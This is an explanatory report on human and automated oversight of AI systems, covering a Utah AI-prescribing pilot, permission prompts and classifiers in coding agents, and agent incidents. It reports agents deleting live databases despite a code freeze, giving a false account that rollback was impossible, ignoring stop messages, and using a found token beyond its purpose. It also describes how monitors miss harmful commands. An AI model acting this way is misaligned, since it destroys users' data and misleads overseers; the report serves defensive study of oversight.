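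ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's description of the program's three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician. ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

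Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval before it can move to the next stage. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot begin before 28 December 2026.

This design avoids some of what went wrong at Cigna. The first reviewers see each case before anything happens, two of them judge it separately, and 100 patients are few enough for them to review each case carefully. But a company physician may hesitate to report a result that would delay the company's next stage. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. The state could reduce this conflict by having outside dermatologists choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

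### What each stage can rule out

If the AI gets a share p of its prescriptions wrong, the chance that n prescriptions contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Reviewers who find no errors in n prescriptions can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. The table assumes one prescription per patient and, for illustration, 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage.

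| Stage | Cases a physician checks | Highest error rate consistent with finding no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the prescription goes out | 100 | 3% |
| Review of every case afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| 10% sample, one month | 100 | 3% |
| 10% sample, five months | 500 | 0.6% |

If the 500 patients include the first 100, the second stage covers only 400 and the limit is 0.75 percent. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes these patients as roughly the next 500, in which case a clean record over both stages would lower the limit to 0.5 percent.

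Even if the first stage found no errors, as many as three in every hundred prescriptions could thus still be wrong. That may be acceptable for a mild cream when the patient can message a physician at any time, but not for a drug that can kill. The absence of serious adverse events is even weaker evidence of safety, because they should be rare with these treatments. If one patient in a thousand had a serious reaction, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 10 percent among the first 100 patients and 45 percent among the first 600.

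The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share c of them, the limit rises to 3/(c × n). Second readers in the breast-screening study caught about half of the mistakes. At that rate, finding no errors in 100 prescriptions rules out only error rates above 6 percent. Nolla could measure c by planting a few wrong prescriptions among those awaiting approval, as airports test baggage screeners with pictures of weapons.

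Nolla can advance without perfect agreement from physicians, because the target is 95 percent. If physicians disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10 percent. Many disagreements will be harmless, because two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams. The state also needs to know how many involved the wrong diagnosis or an unsafe drug, since the agreement percentage doesn't show this.

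The same applies to Nolla's earlier testing. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations, and Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. If both figures describe the same cases, clinicians may have disagreed with the AI in up to about 400 of them.

Utah's earlier pilot takes more care to check each class of drug separately. In that pilot, another company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class, and after that about 10 percent at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Finding no errors in the first 250 would rule out error rates above 1.2 percent for that class. Nolla's first 100 patients are a single group. If the AI divided them equally among five treatments, each would have 20 cases, and finding no errors would rule out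 only error rates above roughly 15 percent for any one treatment.

### What should bring back full review

The pilot should return to advance approval immediately after a serious adverse event or too many disagreements. If physicians normally disagree with 5 percent of prescriptions, a monthly sample of 100 will contain ten or more disagreements only about 3 percent of the time, so a rule that restored full review at ten would cause few false alarms. It would detect a rise in the disagreement rate to 15 percent in about 94 percent of months, but a rise to 10 percent only about half the time.

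Small samples make such a rule much weaker. If Nolla issued 200 prescriptions a month, a physician would check 20. If a software update made 2 percent of prescriptions wrong, the physician would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one error that month.

Some changes should restart the count even if no error has appeared. Fadul told KSL he would like to offer the service to patients as young as 13, and the company is exploring birth control. A clean record with adults and acne creams is little evidence of how the system would perform with younger patients or birth control. A new version of the AI model should also go back to the first stage, or at least to review of every case.

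The last trigger should be a missed deadline. If a physician does not finish reviewing the monthly sample on time, the software should require approval for every prescription until the review is complete. Otherwise, a busy month could end the sampling without anyone deciding to end it.

The accounts by ABC News, KSL and ASCO AI in Oncology give conditions for moving forward but mention none for returning to fuller review. The safety protocol attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla may still contain such a rule. If it doesn't, the state cannot add one alone, because all parties, including the company, must sign an amendment. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) let its director amend the protocol in writing. The draft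 also required monthly figures on how often physicians agreed with the AI, and allowed either side to end the pilot at any time. But officials may hesitate to shut down a whole programme over a few bad weeks, and an automatic return to full review would spare them that choice.

Doctors outside the companies can also raise concerns, if the state involves them early enough. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and strongly recommended suspending that pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement was "a controlled test" of safety and governance. The director of the state's AI office told KSL that members of the board took part in planning the Nolla pilot.

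## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A programmer who works with an AI coding agent may get about a hundred approval requests in a day, usually while doing something else. That is about as many prescriptions as Nolla's physicians approve in the entire first stage of their pilot. In August 2026, Anthropic began sending most of the requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, to an automated check by default. It argued that many users were no longer reading them, and published an experiment in which people and the automated check judged the same dangerous commands.

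### When a coding agent asks

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. The programmer types a request, such as "fix the failing test". The model chooses an action, a program called the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one session can run to hundreds of these rounds. The agent runs with the programmer's privileges, so it can delete anything the programmer can.

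The harness asks the user for permission before some actions. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before the agent changes a project file. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets the model edit project files freely but runs the model's commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can reach. If a command fails in the sandbox, Codex asks whether to run it again outside.

Shell commands are harder to judge than edits. A prompt to approve an edit shows the new text, but a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` shows only the script's name, and the script could contain anything.

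### How one "yes" becomes a standing permission

Zhong and colleagues reproduce a permission prompt from a session in which the user had told Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed a dense script and offered "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i" as one of the answers. The command `sed -i` edits files in place, so choosing that answer would also approve later edits to other files.

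Users can write similar permissions, called allow-rules, into a settings file. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" covers any Python program the agent writes, including one that empties a folder. Bypass mode turns off the prompts altogether.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had a rule like the Python rule, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

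Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed all commands beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that launched Codex in its unrestricted mode.

A programmer might set a rule that lets an agent run Python so that it can run a test. Three weeks later, the same rule would let the agent run a script against the customer database, and no prompt would appear to remind her of the rule. The importer's "don't ask again" setting had the same effect. Such settings are tempting because prompts interrupt work. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

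### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described actual harm to someone, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw with no known victim.

The user's review, or the lack of it, was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 a prompt appeared but explained too little. Six reports had both problems. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

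Restrictions in the harness often failed too. In 77 reports, rules for the harness's own tools did not apply to shell commands, so an agent that could not delete a file with the built-in tool could still delete it by running `rm`. In 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover the data. Where the agent's reaction was known, 68 percent of the agents carried on as if nothing had happened.

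These reports help explain how damage happens, but not how often it happens. People don't post complaints about prompts that worked, and the number of sessions behind the 290 reports is unknown, so the reports can't show whether users in bypass mode suffer more damage than users who click "approve" on everything.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, put the figure at 93 percent. When the agent instead presents a plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time.

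Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 99 percent of requests (713 of 720) in an illustrative snapshot of the company's internal use.

Developers' responses to plans are more informative. They reject plans more often than any other kind of request, though they may do so because they prefer another approach and not because the plan is dangerous. A plan describes a whole task, so they can compare it with what they wanted. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of approval steps in software development, plan approval is off by default in Claude Code, and users have to select a mode that requires it.

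Many developers say they approve some agent actions without close review. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. In a separate survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The share was almost as high, at 61 percent, among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, so many developers who review code carefully do not review actions with the same care.

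Developers who knew about the danger did not review actions more closely either. In the same survey, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for how long and how often they had used agents.

### 1,053 planted commands

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing harmful. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, the language model that does the automated checking.

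The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The table's other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
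| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6 percent. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

Part of the reason is that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have blocked about 16 (13.6 percent) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they blocked 6 (5 percent). Citibank's extra reviewers added little because they shared a false belief about the payment screen. Here, some commands may have looked harmless to everyone.

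Testers blocked about 17 percent of the commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline agrees with the habituation experiments on browser and phone warnings. But testers missed five in six commands even early in a session, so tiredness within the session explains only a small part of the failure. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", not understood the commands, or had too little reason to care.

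### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when agents run longer without stopping. It reports that business customers who use auto mode, its name for the automated check, complete about 25 percent more code changes. This financial interest is a reason to examine the study closely, although the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for a modest bias to explain.

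A more serious problem is that the testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose. An engineer who sees a command aimed at her own company's database has more to lose and knows the system better. The experiment is good evidence about how people approve prompts on work they do not care about, which may describe many routine sessions. However, it probably understates what a careful engineer would catch on her own system.

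The announcement also omits how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If there were only twenty, the classifier's 89 percent would be based on twenty cases repeated many times. The announcement does not report whether the vendor randomized the position of the planted prompt. If it did not, the testers who saw the prompt after 50 others may have been faster, less careful workers from the start. The announcement also does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

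Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

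This comparison is observational. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects or better habits. The flagging may also have distorted the result. If the safety systems flag sessions in which auto mode blocked a dangerous command, those sessions add to the auto mode total without adding harm, which lowers auto mode's percentage.

People can do better with other prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. The 34 who reviewed each action individually saw 18 requests in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Seven of the requests went beyond the task, and participants blocked 59.6 percent of those. The test was easier than Anthropic's, with fewer prompts and a much higher share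 of bad ones, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that 13.6 percent is not a fixed limit on human attention.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

If each request uses up some attention, a system that asks more often could be less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. No people took part, and Turan assumed the shape of the decline instead of measuring it. When the reviewer has reached request number ℓ, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

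r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfect for the first C requests, then loses two percentage points with each further request, but never falls below 20 percent.

Suppose the reviewer's capacity is 25 requests and an attacker hides one malicious action after 50 routine ones. If the guard sends 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, that is 44 requests, and the malicious action is number 45. The chance of catching it is 1 − 0.02 × (45 − 25) = 0.6, so the attack succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the guard sends only 26 percent of routine actions, that is 13 requests. The malicious action is then number 14, which is within the reviewer's capacity, so the reviewer always catches it.

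The guard that asks less often may also let a dangerous action through without asking, which this example leaves out. Turan's main simulation includes both kinds of failure, using 125 actions that Turan labelled by hand. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64 percent of actions to the reviewer and still let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 percent when every action went to the reviewer.

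Anthropic's testers do not fit Turan's model well. Even early in a session, they caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, less than the model's reviewer catches when completely exhausted. For reviewers like them, reducing the number of prompts would help only a little unless the prompts also improved.

### Automated review becomes the default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

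In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because programmers can review and undo such edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. Nor does it receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions.

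The classifier works in two passes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, a quick first pass blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. A slower second pass reconsidered the blocked ones and brought false alarms down to 0.4 percent. This came at a price: on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the share of misses rose from about 7 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. "Clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.)

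When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval, or stops if it is running unattended. Some other defaults are also fail-safe. If auto mode is unavailable, the session starts in manual mode, and a downloaded project's settings cannot switch a user into auto or bypass mode.

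In auto mode, the fallback shows programmers only the actions that the classifier has blocked. They can correct its false alarms, but nothing alerts them when it allows a dangerous command, just as nothing alerts them when an old allow-rule does.

Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). In an earlier article, it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in that setting. The classifier also blocks production deployments by default, which gives some protection to users who forget the advice.

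Claude Code's auto mode suspends broad allow-rules, such as the one for Python, and sends those commands to the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. If a programmer switches to manual mode for a delicate database change, the agent's Python commands could therefore run with neither a classifier check nor a prompt. She should delete the old rules before switching, and Claude Code could list them whenever someone changes modes.

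OpenAI had released a similar system, Auto-review, in April 2026, which relies more on the sandbox. Of 10,000 actions in the company's snapshot, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. Instead, a second AI agent reviewed them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

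In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it into approving commands. They also say it should not count as protection against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the two products against instructions hidden in web pages and other content. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so nearly all of the difference comes from the models.

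### What the automated checks miss

The planted commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, but many real mistakes are harmful only because of something the user never said. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested such cases with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. She means only her own files, but the agent proposes deleting a colleague's as well, and the LLM permission checker approves.

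The researchers later added a sentence to each request to specify whose files the agent could change and in which part of the system. They then had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Actions outside the permitted scope | Approved in the original run | Approved once the request stated the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 8% |
| Codex | 84 | 93% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% |

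Repeating the test without the extra sentence gave 67, 92 and 80 percent, so the sentence accounted for most of the difference. The table is not a fair ranking of the products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions. Stronger checker models did not reliably help. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, and no checker can be expected to enforce unwritten rules.

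The user knows whose files she meant, so she has an advantage over the classifier in these cases. However, Yang and colleagues did not test whether people would have noticed the problem in a permission prompt. Stating the scope at the start worked best. When the agents repeated the tasks with that extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

Checkers also miss harm that is not visible in the command. `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a destructive tool (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026). Harm occurred in 71.6 percent of the tasks without any approval step and in 62.7 percent with Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's classifier. Anthropic's own model might have done better, but it would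 also have to judge each command without seeing its effects.

An alternative called Caper first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network access, then gives an AI approver a short list of what changed. If the approver refuses, Caper undoes everything. Used in place of auto mode's classifier, it cut the share of harmed tasks to 6.9 percent. It also blocked 2 percent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Caper cannot undo effects outside the sealed copy, and a malicious program might detect the test and do nothing harmful until it ends.

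### Fewer prompts or better reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI would replace most prompts with automated checks. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) instead propose redesigning the process around the reviewers. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because someone who approves an agent's work all day becomes less attentive, loses their understanding of the project, and eventually loses the skill to judge the work. This extends Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI agents.

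They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Companies train models partly on users' reactions. A tired reviewer tends to approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, so training on those approvals could teach a model to write summaries that discourage scrutiny. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk and have not measured it.

Two of the proposed remedies are already used in other fields: having reviewers make their own judgment first, and planting errors for them to catch. Other proposals are to group related actions so that a person reviews one complete piece of work, give reviewers breaks and move them between tasks, and assign review to someone who does not benefit from approval.

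The last of these would affect coding agents the most, because the programmer who approves a command is usually the person waiting for the result.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that users can evaluate a search result before anything is done with it, whereas an agent takes actions itself. They also respond to the objection that well-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary, arguing that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current rules still require oversight. They concede that users often dislike added friction and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. They did not test their proposals on coding agents.

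Mitchell and colleagues, like Anthropic, want automated checks and fewer approvals, and Anthropic still keeps people in charge of the riskiest changes. They differ on whether the remaining human review can be good enough to justify the effort. For routine shell commands, Anthropic's experiment favours the automated check by a wide margin. But it provides little evidence about a redesigned review, because the testers saw ordinary prompts. A fairer test would plant the same commands but show some testers the files each command would change.

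People are more useful where the classifier lacks information, mainly at the start and end of a task. At the start, the programmer can say which files the agent may touch, though she may not want to commit to a rule. In Yan's experiment, another group could set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who set no rules and decided on each action separately. A harness could draft a specific limit from the request, such as "only files owned by you", for her to correct.

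The user can review what the agent did after it finishes. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. It asks in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. The user makes one decision about results instead of many guesses about commands. But one decision about 200 changed files may get no more attention than 200 prompts, and 55 percent of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues found large changes difficult to review. The review screen should therefore show deletions and changes outside the project first.

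Someone also has to check the actions the classifier approves. A small random sample would seldom include a rare harmful action, and Nolla's monthly checks have the same limit. Running a few dozen known bad commands through a test copy after every update would measure the classifier's catch rate within minutes. The set should include commands that are harmful only because of what the user meant or what a script contains, since the checkers have missed those most often.

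## The Replit database deletion and pauses enforced outside the agent

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted an app's live database after the app's owner had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. That written instruction was the only review step. No prompt appeared before the deletion, and no second model checked the command.

### The deletion

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. He was making an app for its members on Replit, a website where users describe what they want and an AI agent writes the code. By the ninth day he had declared a code freeze. The project's instruction file read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and he had told the agent to show him every change before making it.

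According to Tianzhou's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (2026), the deletion happened at 4:26 a.m. After some of its database queries came back empty, the agent ran `npm run db:push`, which changes a database's tables to match the structure described in the code. This deleted every table. Tianzhou's company sells software that controls database changes, so Tianzhou has a motive to stress the danger, but Lemkin's account agrees on the main facts. The database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's *Replits new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*.

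Accounts differ on what the agent's often-cited eleven warnings were about. SaaStr describes them as warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin on the eleven warnings just after describing a different fault, in which the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The warnings may therefore have been about another instruction, though nobody disputes that Lemkin had declared a freeze.

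At the time, Replit used a single database for testing and live data, and the agent had full access to it. Lemkin had not realised this. The agent could delete the data without bypassing any safeguard, because the command was valid, the account had permission to give it, and the database had no way to detect the freeze.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had deleted the database and had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. That is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation whenever a user asks for one. The agent also replied that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. SaaStr blames the false answer partly on the agent's lack of access to Replit's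 documentation about backups.

Lemkin lost about 100 hours but no revenue, because the app had not launched commercially. On 20 July he tried another freeze. The agent broke it within seconds of his posting that such freezes could not be enforced.

### What Replit changed

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, an easier way to restore old versions, and a mode in which the agent could only chat and plan. That mode prevents changes while the user stays in it, but once he asks the agent to build something, nothing stops it from also changing a part he wanted frozen. Tom's Hardware took the mode to mean that a code freeze would now hold, but SaaStr was right to doubt it.

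Separating the databases is a much stronger measure. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported it as a beta release in July 2025. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent now reads live data through a copy that it cannot write to. The same command would now destroy test data. Changes to the structure of the live database wait until the user publishes a new version. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves.

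A user can still lose data when publishing. If the agent has renamed a column, the user must confirm the rename on the publishing screen, or Replit drops the column's data. It would be safer to block publication until the user gives a clear answer.

The restriction also covers only databases that Replit manages. If a user stores the password to an outside database in the project, what the agent can do there depends on the access that password grants. Replit still explains how to recognise older apps in which development and production share one database, so some users may lack the protection they have read about.

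### Instructions that agents lose or ignore

Lemkin's agent ignored an instruction, but an agent can also lose one, as happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, in February 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a computer at home and took messages from her phone. She asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

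This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. Agents do this because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. The summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she sent four messages, the last being "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept deleting emails until she ran to the computer.

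Her stop messages went to the same model that had lost the first instruction. A stop control outside the model, such as a button that ends the program, would not have depended on how the model handled her messages. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been better still, because the agent needed only that to make the suggestions she had asked for.

Instructions have some effect. When the scope was stated, the agents tested by Yang and colleagues stayed within it in all 384 runs, but that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8 percent (3 ÷ 384). At that rate, a company that gives its agents 100 tasks a day would see an out-of-scope action on most days. Yue's instruction had also worked until conditions changed. These incidents show that a written rule can fail, but how often is unknown because nobody has counted the freezes that agents respected.

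### A credential that was not missing

If a rule in a prompt is only a request, the obvious alternative is to withhold the password or key that the dangerous action requires. An incident at PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software, shows how hard that can be. Its founder described it in April 2026 (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in its staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an API token, a long password that programs use, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its user to delete live data. The agent used it and deleted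 the production database within nine seconds.

The agent also had written rules, including one that told it never to run destructive "git" commands unless the user explicitly asked. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover storage volumes. A token without permission to delete blocks all deletions, including those that people writing rules fail to foresee.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had such a token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over everything. Railway's reply (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or one environment, but concedes that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. According to The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, even the narrowest token could do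 anything within its environment. If so, both sides are partly right, because PocketOS could have limited the token to one environment, but any token that could change web addresses in production could also delete the production database.

Withholding a credential therefore stops an agent only if the credential is absent from every file, setting and logged-in program the agent can reach. The credentials it can reach must also allow no more than their owners believe. A team can test the first condition by searching the agent's workspace for keys, and the second by trying a forbidden action with each key it finds.

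Railway recovered the data after Crane had already restored a three-month-old backup. It also made a 48-hour undo period the default for volumes deleted by programs. Previously, people who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request from a program deleted the volume immediately.

A delay of this kind gives people time to veto a deletion, which goes ahead unless someone cancels it. It suits a busy database, because people notice immediately when the data is gone. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A delay would do less to protect a table of old invoices, which people might not miss until the delay had ended. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday, before most accountants were back at work.

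### An approval as a state machine

A team can make an agent wait by putting a separate program, the gate, between the agent and the live database. The gate holds the only password that allows deletions, so the agent can request a deletion but cannot perform one.

The gate treats each request as a state machine, so the request is always in one of a few named states and can move between them only in ways the designers listed.

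| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has submitted one exact action | Pending if the request is valid, otherwise denied |
| Pending | The reviewers have the request | Approved, denied or expired |
| Approved | Someone other than the requester has accepted this exact action | Executed, or expired if time runs out or anything has changed |
| Denied | A reviewer or a rule has refused it | None |
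| Expired | The request or its approval is no longer valid | None |
| Executed | The gate has carried out the action once and recorded the result | None |

A request can reach "executed" only from "approved". In the importer's payment software, a "pending" request also moved to "executed" if nobody responded. Here it moves to "expired" instead, and the agent has to submit a new request.

*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, shows how to tie an approval to one action. The software computes a digest of the request, a short code that changes if any character of the request changes. The approval contains that digest, the reviewer's identity, a 15-minute expiry time and a random number that the gate will accept only once. If the agent adds a second table to the request after approval, the digests no longer match and the gate rejects the request. If the agent submits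 the same approval twice, the gate rejects the second submission because the number has already been used.

In the slides, the software also rechecks the facts just before it acts, because they can change while a request waits. For example, a developer at the furniture importer asks an agent to clear out old data, and the agent proposes deleting a table of suppliers from 2019.

| Time | Event | State |
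|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The agent asks to delete `suppliers_2019` from the live database | Proposed |
| 14:03 | The gate finds the table, counts 48,210 rows and notifies two database administrators, who have until 16:03 | Pending |
| 14:20 | One administrator approves, and the approval is good until 14:35 | Approved |
| 14:26 | The gate counts again before deleting and finds 48,213 rows | Expired |
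| 15:40 | The developer has found and corrected an invoicing program that still wrote to the table, and the agent submits a new request | Proposed, then pending |
| 15:58 | The administrator approves the new request | Approved |
| 16:01 | The row count is unchanged. The gate saves a backup, deletes the table, confirms that it is gone and writes a receipt | Executed |

The three new rows showed that the "old" table was in use. The administrator could not have seen this at 14:20 and did nothing wrong by approving. If neither administrator had answered by 16:03, the table would have stayed in place for another day and taken up a little storage.

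The administrators must approve requests through something the agent cannot use. An agent on the developer's computer may be able to control her browser, including any page where she is logged in. If she could approve requests on that page, so could the agent. Requiring a physical security key or a confirmation on a separate phone prevents this. Crane likewise calls for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself.

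### Where the block belongs

Tianzhou would have the gate read each database command and reject any that deletes a table or erases rows without specifying which ones. This check has to happen at the database because a sandbox on the agent's computer detects only a network connection, not the command sent over it.

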